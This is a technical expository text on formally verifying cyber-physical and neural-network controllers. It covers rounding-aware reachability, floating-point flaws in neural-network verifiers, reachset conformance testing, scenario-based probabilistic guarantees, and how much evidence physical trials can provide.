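To enclose the solution of ẋ = x over the first 0.1 s, the software starts with a trial interval, say [1, 1.2]. While x is in this interval, its rate of change is also between 1 and 1.2, so x can rise by at most 0.12 during the step, from 1 to 1.12. Since x cannot reach 1.2, the trial interval contains the solution at every instant of the step, including those between recorded states. A trial interval of [1, 1.05] would fail because the same calculation allows x to reach 1.105. The software would then have to try a larger interval or a shorter step.

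The confirmed interval leads to a much tighter result. By Taylor's theorem,

x(0.1) = 1 + 0.1 + (0.1²/2)·c,

where c is the second derivative of x at some unknown moment during the step. For this equation, the second derivative is x itself, which is between 1 and 1.12. So x(0.1) is between 1.105 and 1.1056, or in [1.105, 1.106] after outward rounding to three decimal places. Forward Euler's answer, 1.1, is outside this range.

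Because the equation is linear, every later step multiplies x by a factor in the same range. After one second, x is between 2.71 and 2.74. This proves that by then the system has hit a wall at x = 2.65 but would not have reached one at x = 2.75.

The calculation accounts for all error from time steps and rounding, so its result holds for the equation, but the plant may not follow that equation. If the plant grows at a rate of 1.1x, it would reach 3.00 after one second, so it hits the wall at 2.75. An engineer can put a range of growth rates into the equation, but choosing that range still requires knowledge of the plant.

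### The wrapping effect and Taylor models

With two or more variables, the intervals form a box, which can fit a moving set of states poorly. For example, the position and velocity of a weight on a frictionless spring trace a circle in suitable units, and a square set of starting states rotates around that circle without growing. After an eighth of a turn, the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. If the software then encloses the larger box in the same way after every eighth of a turn, the box is 16 times as wide after one full turn. Shorter steps widen the box even more, to about 300 times its original width after one turn with steps of 0.1 radians.

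This growth is called the **wrapping effect**. The final box contains the true states, but it may also overlap an obstacle that none of them can reach, so a safe system can fail the check.

One remedy is to use shapes that can turn with the motion, such as zonotopes (flat-sided shapes symmetrical about a centre). Another is a **Taylor model**, a polynomial in the unknown starting values plus a small interval that bounds the polynomial's error. Suppose ẋ = x starts at 1 + d, with d between −0.1 and 0.1. Then x(0.1) = 1.105 + 1.105d + r, where r is between 0 and 0.0011. Subtracting the start gives a displacement of 0.105 + 0.105d + r, which is between 0.094 and 0.117. Plain intervals do not capture the fact that both positions depend on the same d, so they give [0.994, 1.217] − [0.9, 1.1] = [−0.106, 0.317], which wrongly includes backward motion.

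### Which tools control rounding

Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare six current tools on nonlinear systems.

| Tool | Method | Treatment of rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | Rigorous numerical enclosures | Controls it in every operation |
| DynIbex | Runge–Kutta steps with guaranteed error bounds | Includes it in the bounds |
| JuliaReach | Taylor models | Includes it through interval bounds |
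| CORA | Zonotopes and other sets | Leaves it out |
| KeYmaera X | Symbolic proof | Uses exact symbolic reasoning |
| PRoTECT | Barrier functions found by numerical optimisation | None described |

The entry for CORA is based on two other sources. According to Geretti (2021), CORA ignores rounding because its main purpose is to let researchers try out new algorithms quickly. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) still lists it among the tools that assume exact arithmetic.

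A tool that controls rounding may still analyse a different system from the one intended. In one of the 2026 problems, a car follows a planned path despite measurement errors and disturbances to its steering and acceleration. JuliaReach took 32 s to verify that the car would not collide, CORA took 152 s and DynIbex took 573 s. The problem lets the disturbances change at any moment, but JuliaReach treated them as unknown constants, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that pushes the car first one way and then the other. In the comparison by Sasaki and colleagues, the tool immrax modelled the neural network as updating its commands continuously, although the cruise controller in one of the problems updates only every 0.1 s.

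A symbolic proof can sometimes avoid numerical error. In a chemical-reaction problem, three concentrations always add up to 1. Four numerical tools took between 25 seconds and 107 minutes to compute the concentrations over time and confirm the sum to within 0.00001. KeYmaera X took 0.2 seconds to prove symbolically that the sum is exactly 1.

### Proofs about neural networks and the code that runs them

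A neural-network controller adds its own rounding errors to the control loop. Most of the evidence about these errors comes from image classifiers, where a verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that such proofs can be wrong about the running program. Jia and Rinard dimmed an image until a verifier called MIPVerify could only just prove that no allowed change to the image would change its label. They then took the allowed image that came closest to changing the label and altered its pixels by less than a millionth at a time, trying to make rounding change the label. This worked in 82 of 320 attempts (64 images, with five ways of running the same networks). The successes ranged from 8 of 64 for one method on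 a graphics processor to 32 of 64 for a faster but less accurate method.

A more conservative verifier, CROWN, certified none of the dimmed images that Jia and Rinard tested it on. They then designed a network for which CROWN's proof was also wrong.

Interval arithmetic does not fully solve the problem, because outward rounding guarantees bounds on the exact answer, and a deployed computer's answer may fall outside them. For example, evaluating 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ from left to right in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic is exact at every step, so an interval program returns [2, 2]. A computer that starts with 2⁵³ and adds each 1 separately loses both to rounding and ends with 0. Szász and colleagues proved that such cases exist for every fixed rounding mode if the computer may add the numbers in any order. A verifier's intervals do contain the deployed program's output if the verifier knows the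 order and precision the program will use and follows them exactly.

To test existing verifiers, researchers built handwritten-digit classifiers with hidden switches that respond to the computer's precision or order of addition. One classifier was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. The researchers ran ten verifier configurations on 100 images, and all ten missed both the precision-based switch and the hardest order-based switch. However, none of the eight computing set-ups they tried triggered that order-based switch.

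Verifying the program's code would avoid some of this guesswork, because the code specifies the precision and much of the order. Verified compilers can then carry properties of the source code over to the machine code. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs with known correct verdicts. One program checks that x/(1 + |x|) never decreases as x rises. This holds in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the result falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003. On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts for 11% of the programs and incorrect ones for 3%, so roughly a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. They also could not reliably check more than one network layer at a time.

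How much this matters for an ordinary network depends on the size of its rounding errors. Murray examined a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and has a formal correctness proof. It checks that the gap between the network's highest score and every other score is larger than any allowed change to the image could close. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only when the allowed change was around a millionth or less. At the standard limits of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found none among the test images.

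Murray then added a million to each value in one layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the next. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding erases small differences between the network's scores. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. A similar change to an object classifier produced at least 370 false certificates.

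Murray's remedy works like the disturbance bound w. It calculates a limit on the rounding error and requires the gap between scores to exceed that limit as well. The resulting certifier rejected every known false certificate. The share of certified images fell only from 95.7% to 95.5% for the original digit classifier, but from 46.1% to 18.9% for the object classifier. Measuring the network's behaviour in 64-bit arithmetic raised the object classifier's share to 33.0%. For networks that run in 64-bit arithmetic, the share did not fall.

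The closed loop can amplify rounding errors just as it amplifies model errors, but rounding errors usually start out much smaller. With L = 1.05, a rounding error of a ten-millionth of a metre per step grows to about a quarter of a millimetre after 100 steps.

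## Testing whether a machine behaves as its model allows

Verified software can enclose every behaviour that a model's equations allow, but the machine may still do something else. Engineers look for such behaviour by comparing recordings of the machine with the model, which requires them to define what counts as a match. These definitions are called **conformance** relations, and they differ in which proofs an engineer can carry over from the model to the machine.

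### Machines that switch

The comparison is hardest for **hybrid systems**, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, after which different equations apply. For example, a robot's fingertip moves smoothly until it touches a table, and then a large force appears within milliseconds. A switch also occurs when a gearbox changes ratio or a control program goes from cruising to emergency braking.

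Near a switch, a small error in timing causes a large error in value. If a model's ball hits the floor 10 ms before the real one, arriving at 5 m/s and rebounding at 4 m/s, then for those 10 ms the two balls are moving in opposite directions and their velocities differ by about 9 m/s. A bound on the error at each instant has to allow for that difference.

### One thermostat, three comparisons

Suppose that in a model of a thermostat, the room starts at 18 °C and the heater warms it by 1 °C per minute. The heater switches off at 22 °C, and the room then cools at the same rate. The real thermostat differs only in switching the heater off 6 seconds late, at 22.1 °C. Five minutes after the start, the model's room is at 21 °C and the real room is at 21.2 °C.

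*Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) defines conformance as closeness in both time and value. Every point in either recording must have a counterpart in the other within τ in time and ε in value. If the switches are observable, both points must also come after the same number of switches. The late thermostat conforms to its model with τ = 6 s and ε = 0.1 °C. The two balls also conform once τ is 10 ms.

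Closeness guarantees that the real thermostat obeys a temperature limit only if the model stays below that limit by more than ε. For example, the model never exceeds 22.05 °C, but the real thermostat does. Mohaqeqi and Mousavi (2016) note in *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata* that this definition of closeness ignores which signals a system sends. A thermostat that reports ON when its model reports OFF can therefore pass if the temperatures match.

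**Hybrid input-output conformance** would catch the wrong signal. After any history that the model allows, the machine may send only signals that the model could send at that point, and its continuous motion must follow a path that the model could follow. The relation is exact, so the late thermostat fails. The thermostat would pass if the engineer changed the model to let the heater switch off anywhere between 22 and 22.1 °C.

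*Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) defines **reachset conformance**, which requires only that the model's reachable set at each moment contain every output the machine can produce at that moment. The original model can reach only 21 °C after five minutes, so the late thermostat fails again. The changed model can reach anything from 21 to 21.2 °C, so the thermostat passes.

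The machine does not have to follow any single run of the model. In an example by Roehm and colleagues, the machine's output is a sine wave between −0.5 and 0.5, while the model's output is a constant between −1 and 1. No run of the model produces the sine wave, but a proof that the output never exceeds 1 holds for both. A proof that the output stays positive if it starts positive holds only for the model.

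| Relation | Late thermostat compared with the original model | What carries over when the relation holds |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness in time and value | Passes with τ = 6 s, ε = 0.1 °C | Fixed limits that the model respects by more than ε |
| Input-output conformance | Fails | Whatever is true of all the model's runs, including the order of events, for inputs the model covers |
| Reachset conformance | Fails | Limits on the output at each moment |

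### Why safety proofs need reachset conformance

Reachset conformance is sufficient for carrying over a safety proof, because the machine cannot reach anything that the model cannot. Roehm, Rausch and Althoff (2022) prove in *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems* that it is also necessary. If the machine can produce some output at a time when the model cannot, we can define every output outside the model's reachable set at that time as unsafe. The model is then safe by definition but the machine is not, so this safety proof does not carry over.

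The argument is about carrying over every possible safety specification, so an engineer who cares about only one may not need full conformance. For example, if the thermostat reaches 22.15 °C, it breaks conformance with the changed model but stays within a limit of 25 °C.

### Finding the smallest sets that enclose the recordings

A model that allows any behaviour conforms to every machine, but an engineer can't prove anything useful with it. In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, Lützow and Althoff (2024) therefore look for the model that allows as little behaviour as possible. They minimise the total size of the reachable sets while requiring every recorded measurement to lie inside the set for its test and time step.

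For example, suppose a cart moves as commanded, except for a disturbance of at most a per step, and its position sensor can be wrong by at most b. After k steps, a reading can differ from the prediction by up to ka + b. In one test, the readings were off by 2, 3 and 4 cm after one, two and three steps. This gives three conditions (in cm):

a + b ≥ 2, 2a + b ≥ 3, 3a + b ≥ 4.

The total size to minimise is (a + b) + (2a + b) + (3a + b) = 6a + 3b. The minimum is 9, at a = b = 1. Because the conditions and the total are linear, standard software can solve much larger versions of this problem. If the model's equations also have unknown parameters, an outer search adjusts them. This search usually finds a good solution but is not guaranteed to find the best one.

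The recordings determine the noise bound here, whereas in set-membership identification the engineer has to supply it. But the recordings may fit very different bounds. Setting a = 0 and b = 4 also encloses all three readings, with a total of 12. After 100 steps, this model allows an error of 4 cm, while the optimal one allows 101 cm, and a three-step test cannot show which is closer to the truth.

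A safety proof can also be wrong for a machine that passed the conformance check if the proof and the check use different software to compute reachable sets. Suppose the true reachable set of the thermostat model is 21 to 21.2 °C, but imprecise software returns 20.9 to 21.3 °C. A recording of 21.25 °C then passes the conformance check. If the engineer later verifies safety with more precise software, the result may "prove" that the room stays below 21.22 °C at that moment, although the recorded temperature was 21.25 °C. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the verification software to be at least as conservative as the software used for the conformance check.

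### Robots hitting a board

*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) applies this method to physical robots that make contact with a surface. The experiments used two robot arms with three joints each and reaches of 76 and 104 cm. Each arm drove its tip into a wooden board and then pulled back. The model has one mode for free motion and one for contact, in which the board acts like a stiff spring with damping. The fit determines the disturbance sets for each mode and for the switches between them.

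The arms hit the board at seven speeds between 0.1 and 0.25 m/s, five times at each speed. Each 2-second recording contained 2,000 measurements. For the smaller arm, Tang and Althoff fitted the model to the ten recordings at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. The model's reachable sets then enclosed all 15 recordings at 0.125, 0.15 and 0.175 m/s, which they had not used for fitting.

At 0.25 m/s, above the arm's normal limit of 0.2 m/s, some measurements fell outside the sets. The impact at this speed tilted the arm's mounting, and the model does not represent that tilt. Adding one of the 0.25 m/s recordings to the fit produced a model that enclosed all the recordings at that speed and at 0.225 m/s, but the new model was much less precise. Its allowance for error in the force reading during contact rose from about 154 N to 240 N, which is large compared with the example safety limit of 300 N.

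They also tried to cover both arms with one model by adding a single recording of the larger arm at 0.2 m/s. The new model enclosed all measurements from both arms at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s except some position readings of the larger arm at 0.1 m/s, which were outside by less than 0.2 mm for about 0.05 s.

These results are good evidence for speeds between the tested ones. They also show how a model can fail outside that range, because a new physical effect appeared when the speed rose by a quarter. More recordings at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s would probably not have revealed it.

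### Searching for a counterexample

*Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (2018) distinguishes conformance checking, which compares existing recordings with a model, from conformance testing, in which the tester also chooses what to record. A good tester looks for the inputs most likely to expose a mismatch.

Abbas and colleagues automate this search. They give both systems the same input and calculate how far the outputs are from violating closeness. An optimisation program then changes the input to reduce that distance, and a negative value means it has found a counterexample. They can also repeat the search with different values of ε to estimate the smallest ε for which the systems are close. They compared two versions of a car's fuel controller, one with look-up tables and the other with formulas in their place. The estimate was about 0.718 with τ = 0.01 s, although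 the tables and formulas had differed by at most 0.41 in random tests.

They also made 15 altered versions of a navigation model with 16 modes. An altered version passed if its mode never differed from the original's for more than half a second. They ran the search 20 times on each version, with up to 500 tests per run, and found counterexamples for 12 versions. For three of these, the first test in every run found one, but for another, 7 of the 20 runs found none. A single run can therefore produce up to 500 passes from a system that does not conform.

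The search found no counterexample for the other three versions, and Abbas and colleagues conclude that those alterations cannot affect conformance. Ten thousand passed tests per version are strong evidence for this but do not prove it, because the optimisation method is certain to find an existing counterexample only as the number of tests approaches infinity.

All these experiments compared one simulation with another. Tests on a physical machine take longer, can damage it, and may give different results for the same input. Measurements also contain errors, so Roehm and colleagues accept a counterexample only if every output consistent with the reading lies outside the model's reachable set. With a thermometer accurate to 0.1 °C, a reading of 21.35 °C refutes the changed thermostat model, but a reading of 21.25 °C does not, because the room could be at 21.15 °C, which the model allows.

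### What a finite set of recordings supports

A machine that passes any finite number of tests has not been proven to conform to its model, because it could behave differently under an untested input or on the next repetition, though one sound counterexample is enough to refute conformance. Althoff (2023), in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, describes CORA's aim as transferring verification results to "all previous observations of the modeled systems". An engineer could check those observations for safety without a model, so the model is useful only if future behaviour also stays inside the model's reachable sets.

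Passing tests is stronger evidence that a machine behaves as its model allows when the tests are chosen carefully. Roehm and colleagues use the model's reachable sets to choose inputs that should produce different behaviours, and so avoid near-duplicate tests. However, this method relies on the model to predict which tests will differ. For example, if the machine has a mount that tilts and the model leaves this out, the model gives no particular reason to test the speed at which the mount tilts.

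A statistical argument can put a number on the chance that a new recording will stay inside the sets. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove that, averaged over the possible data sets, this chance is at least

1 − p/(n + 1),

where n is the number of recordings and p is the number of parameters fitted to them. The recordings and the new test must be **exchangeable**, meaning that their order carries no information. This is false if all the recordings come from slow impacts and the new test is a fast one.

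Lützow and colleagues demonstrate their method on a car brake mounted on a test bench. They recorded eight stops from 100 km/h, in conditions that included cold, hot, wet and corroded brakes. A model fitted to six of the recordings also enclosed the other two. But with six recordings and six fitted limits on the disturbances, the formula gives a guarantee of only 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. A 95% guarantee would need 119 recordings. All eight stops also used the same pressure command, so even that guarantee would not cover a driver who brakes gently or pumps the pedal. They acknowledge that useful guarantees would need many more tests with varied inputs.

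### Combining models of components

Their main theorem lets engineers test components separately. In the brake, a hydraulic unit produces pressure and the brake pads turn pressure into torque. The engineer computes the possible torques for every pressure in the hydraulic model's reachable set. If that set contains the real pressure and the pad model also conforms, the pad model's reachable set contains the real torque. The same reasoning applies to components side by side, and to feedback loops in which each input depends only on earlier outputs.

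The statistical guarantee also applies to the combined model, but its formula counts the fitted parameters of all the components together. For the hydraulic unit, Lützow and colleagues used a small neural network with 18 limits on its disturbances, and the pad model has three. With 21 limits and eight recordings, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. The combined model enclosed all the recorded torques, but its sets were wider than those of a single model of the whole brake. A 95% guarantee for the combined model would need 419 recordings of each component, under conditions that match the component's use in the full system.

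### When a new recording falls outside

If a recording falls outside the reachable set, any safety proof that used the model no longer applies to the machine. The engineer can enlarge the disturbance sets until the reachable set contains the recording, but must then repeat the proof. For example, if the thermostat switches off 9 seconds late even once, the model must allow temperatures up to 22.15 °C. The repeated proof then succeeds for a limit of 22.2 °C but fails for 22.1 °C.

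The engineer also needs to find out why the machine behaved in a way the model doesn't allow. An unusually long delay may be an extreme case of variation that the model already includes. A tilting mount is an effect new to the model, and one recording is little evidence of how far the mount can tilt. Liu suggests continuing the conformance check during operation, so that the machine can take a fail-safe action when the model stops matching it.

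If the machine has changed, older recordings may no longer describe it. Lützow and colleagues tested this by doubling a gain in the brake's pressure controller, which made the pressure build up faster. The next recording left the old model's reachable set between 0.2 and 0.4 s after the start. They updated the disturbance sets with a setting that keeps at least 99% of their old size, which nearly tripled the allowance for error in the torque. The new model was fitted to enclose the new recording, so that recording is not independent evidence for the model. If no recordings of a changed machine exist yet, they recommend enlarging the sets by a margin based on engineering judgement, which comes with no statistical guarantee.

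## Probabilistic guarantees from sampled scenarios

For the car brake, a formula gave the chance that a new recording would stay inside the model's reachable sets, but eight test stops were too few for a useful result. In a simulator, engineers can run thousands of random cases overnight and use them to bound a controller's violation probability. This method requires no Lipschitz constant or noise bound, but the random cases must come from the same distribution as the cases the machine will meet.

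### Designing against random cases

A controller that must be safe on every possible road has to satisfy infinitely many conditions. The control theorists Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti developed the **scenario approach**, which replaces these conditions with those from N sampled scenarios. Each scenario is one random draw of everything uncertain, such as grip, load and wind. The engineer finds the best design that satisfies the conditions in all N scenarios, then bounds the probability V that this design violates them in a new scenario.

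Suppose the car travelling at 10 m/s should brake as late as is safe. The engineer draws N braking rates b at random and requires the braking distance x to be at least 100/(2b) for each. The smallest x that meets every requirement is the longest stopping distance in the sample. V can exceed ε only if all N draws missed the most slippery fraction ε of roads, which has probability (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 1% and N = 1,375, this probability is just under one in a million. The engineer does not need to know how braking rates are distributed.

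A similar result holds for designs with d adjustable numbers if the problem is convex, which means roughly that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. The scenarios must be independent draws from one distribution, and the best design must be unique. Then

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ (N choose i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1.

The right-hand side is the probability that fewer than d of N independent events happen when each has probability ε. For the braking distance, d = 1, so the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N.

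The number d matters because a convex problem with d adjustable numbers has at most d **support constraints**, the scenarios whose removal would change the best design. The braking-distance problem has one, the most slippery road in the sample. The problem of finding the shortest interval that contains every sampled sensor error has two, the smallest error and the largest. The other scenarios did not affect the design, so they work much like independent tests of it. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), a study of power-plant scheduling, notes that the proofs need convexity only to limit the number of support constraints.

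Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, give a simpler condition that is sufficient for V to be at most ε with confidence 1 − β:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

For ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, this is 200 × (13.8 + 10), or about 4,760 scenarios. Solving the binomial formula directly gives about 3,260. Increasing confidence by lowering β to 10⁻¹² adds only about 2,760 scenarios to the first figure, whereas lowering ε to 0.001 multiplies that figure by ten.

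### When the problem is not convex

Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the number of support constraints can then exceed d. Engineers can instead count them after finding the design. If k scenarios are enough to reproduce it, one standard bound on V, again with confidence 1 − β, is

1 − (β / (N · (N choose k)))^(1/(N−k)).

With 4,764 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 1.9% for k = 10 and 6.1% for k = 50. Because the bound depends on k, the engineer learns how strong the guarantee is only after finishing the design. *Data-Driven Scenario Optimization for Automated Controller Tuning with Probabilistic Performance Guarantees* (2020) applies this kind of count to controller settings.

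To find k, the engineer removes scenarios one at a time and repeats the design to see whether it changes. Counting only the scenarios that the design barely satisfies can give too low a number. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) points out that, in a non-convex problem, a scenario that the design satisfies with room to spare can also be a support constraint. Removing it may make a completely different design the best one. For a neural network, finding k this way could take thousands of training runs.

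### Testing a finished controller

**Statistical model checking** tests a fixed controller on new random scenarios. Because the controller was not fitted to these scenarios, the number of tests needed does not depend on how many parameters it has. If its violation probability is above ε, it passes N tests in a row with probability below (1 − ε)^N. So 459 passes without a failure are enough to show, with 99% confidence, that the violation probability is at most 1%.

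Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (*SMC-ES*, 2026) used a version that requires well over 1,000 consecutive passes. They tested 25 published controllers for four simulated walking and hopping robots, and 19 failed. To train better ones, they add the failed scenarios to the training set, retrain the controller and test it on fresh scenarios, repeating this until it passes.

The 99% confidence applies to each test separately. If training produced 20 unsafe controllers, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 18%. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar objection to another statistical method, which reuses one confidence allowance at several stages. Dividing the 1% allowance among the 20 tests keeps the overall chance of passing an unsafe controller to at most 1%, and raises the required number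 of passes per test only from 459 to 757.

### A cartpole and a quadrotor

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) ran controllers verified in this way on a physical cartpole, a cart on a rail that has to keep a pole upright, and a physical quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The quadrotor's controller set the thrust of each rotor 50 times a second.

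They first used a linear model to prove a simple linear controller safe in a region of starting states. They then trained a neural controller in simulation and tested it on random starts from that region, with ε = 1% and 99% confidence. Each time it passed, they enlarged the region slightly, retrained and tested again. They also trained one version with random errors in its measurements and commands.

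The final verified regions were 6.14 times as large as the original for the cartpole and 224.04 times for the quadrotor. If these are ratios of volume, which the method tries to maximise, then the region's axes grew by an average of about 57% in both cases, and the quadrotor's ratio is larger because it has twelve state variables and the cartpole has four.

For the quadrotor, 1% of the enlarged region has more than twice the volume of the entire original region, so a controller could fail from every start in the original region and still have a violation probability below 1% in the enlarged one. Curcio and colleagues also ran the check on the original regions alone, and their controllers passed there too. Four sets of controllers trained with standard reinforcement learning failed every check, with estimated violation probabilities between 2.55% and 54.05%.

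Tests on the real cartpole used three starting positions, each with and without a powerful fan blowing at the machine. The noise-trained controller settled within 58 to 86 steps, or less than two seconds. The linear controller and the other neural controller usually took between 700 and 1,000 steps. The real quadrotor flew between waypoints in an indoor cage. Both neural controllers completed the course with and without the fan, while the linear controller failed when the fan was on.

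These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about the 1% figure. A few chosen tasks cannot show that a failure rate is below 1%, and the simulated scenarios did not include the fan. The flights with the fan therefore show robustness beyond what the team had verified.

The team also tested controllers from the first stage of training, which had passed the check only in the original region. In a more detailed quadrotor simulator from the manufacturer, neither of the two first-stage controllers completed the course, and one crashed. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer and propose its size as a measure of readiness for deployment. But the final controllers had also trained for longer and on harder cases, and the waypoints may have taken the first-stage controllers outside their smaller verified region.

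*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, weakens the case for region size as a measure. It compared plain neural controllers with "residual" ones, in which a network adds corrections to a fixed linear controller. In simulation, residual quadrotor controllers of all five network sizes passed the same 1% check, while some of the smallest plain ones failed. Residual controllers also had larger verified regions on average, and the residual controller performed better in the manufacturer's simulator.

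On the real quadrotor, the residual controller crashed at both 50 and 100 commands per second, while the plain controller completed the course. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the residual controller's linear part, which relies on an approximate model of the drone. They acknowledge that real-world validity depends on the simulator's accuracy.

### What happens when the real distribution differs

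The verified bound holds for the distribution that the engineer sampled. The **total-variation distance** τ between this distribution and the real one is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. So if the controller breaks the specification with probability at most ε in simulation, it does so with probability at most ε + τ in reality.

The real violation probability can reach this limit. Suppose a simulation contains no icy roads, but 5% of real drives are on ice and the controller fails on every one. If the icy drives replace only drives that would have been safe, a violation probability of 1% in simulation becomes 6% on the road. Many more simulated drives could reduce ε to 0.01%, but the limit would still be 5.01%. The samples carry no information about τ, because the simulator would produce the same samples whatever the real roads were like.

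Total variation can also be too strict. If the real quadrotor is slightly heavier than every simulated one, the two distributions do not overlap, so τ is 1 and the limit is useless, even if the drone flies almost exactly as in the simulation. The **Wasserstein distance** μ avoids this problem because it measures how far, on average, one distribution's outcomes must move to match the other's.

For example, suppose the positions where a car stops in simulation must move by an average of 1 cm to match the real ones. At most 2% of them can need to move by 50 cm or more, since otherwise the average would be above 1 cm. If 1% of simulated stops hit the obstacle or end less than 50 cm from it, at most 3% of real stops can end in a collision. In general, the probability of a real violation is at most the simulated probability of a violation or of coming within a margin r of one, plus μ/r, where μ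 is the average distance the simulated outcomes must move to match the real ones.

*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) extends sampled reachable sets to every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance, but the engineer still has to justify that distance. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025), which studies parked electric cars used as a battery, describes provable guarantees as "extremely challenging" without some connection between the training and deployment distributions. Evidence for that connection has to come from the real system, where trials are slower and fewer than in simulation.

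### Samples from a single run

Engineers can sample the real machine instead of a simulator, but consecutive measurements from one run are not independent. At 50 measurements a second, a ten-second gust affects 500 measurements, which together are closer to one independent sample of the wind than to 500.

Zieglmeier and colleagues face this problem with a controller that uses its own past prediction errors as scenarios. They assume that errors more than M steps apart are independent and keep only every (M + 1)th one. If errors a second apart are independent, collecting 4,760 of them takes about 79 minutes. Spacing the errors out does not widen the range of conditions they cover, so they may still all come from one battery on one afternoon.

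Their theorem also covers only new draws from the stored errors. That distribution gives zero probability to any error larger than those stored, even if such an error is likely in the future. They propose a version that keeps replacing old errors with recent ones, which reduced violations in simulation. They acknowledge that the theorem does not cover this version, because the distribution changes over time.

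Dependence also limits guarantees about single steps. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, sample random states to find a set in which most states have a command that keeps the system in the set at the next step. They measure "most" by volume and state that this is a chosen reference, not the distribution of states the system visits. If the exceptions make up 1% of the volume but lie around the system's normal operating point, the system could enter them on almost every run. Sampling whole runs, as Curcio and colleagues do, avoids this problem because each run includes the states the controller leads to.

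### Controllers that change their surroundings

Deploying a new controller can change the distribution of scenarios it faces. Suppose an engineer records traffic around human drivers and uses the recordings to design a self-driving car that leaves larger gaps. Other drivers start cutting into those gaps, so the car meets situations that were rare in the recordings. Even a perfect sample of the earlier traffic would not represent the traffic around the new car.

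In *Performative Scenario Optimization*, Zhu and Han (2026) let the distribution of scenarios depend on the design. They look for a design that is best under the distribution it produces by repeatedly deploying a design, drawing new scenarios and finding the best design for those scenarios.

Suppose that recordings made with a gap of g metres show that the next design needs a gap of 20 + 0.5g. Starting from 20 m, the gap becomes 30, 35 and then 37.5 m, and approaches 40 m. If the next design instead needs 20 + 1.1g, the gap grows every round without settling. Zhu and Han prove that the process converges if a change in one design always leads to a smaller change in the next, which requires the design to have only a weak effect on its surroundings. The number of scenarios per round must also grow, but only logarithmically.

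On a physical machine, each round runs a controller whose guarantee comes from conditions the previous controller produced. In the converging example, the engineer designs the 30 m gap using traffic recorded around a 20 m gap. The convergence theorem applies to the design the process eventually reaches, so it does not bound the accident risk in earlier rounds.

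## What a limited number of physical trials can establish

Physical trials can measure how much a simulator's behavior differs from the real machine's. But each trial takes time, wears out parts and may end in a crash, so most teams run only tens of them.

### What a run of successes shows

As in statistical model checking, a controller that fails a random trial with probability p passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A controller that fails one trial in four still has a 5.6% chance of passing ten in a row. To find the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

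p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. If the engineer then changes the controller to fix the problem, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different controller.

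The formula also requires trials drawn at random from the conditions in which the machine will work. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are random only because its inputs are random. Three hundred runs from the same starting position on the same floor may therefore test little more than one input.

### Failure rates too low to test for

Some machines need failure rates far below 0.1%. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years. Showing the rate at 95% confidence would take about three times as long, even if no copy failed.

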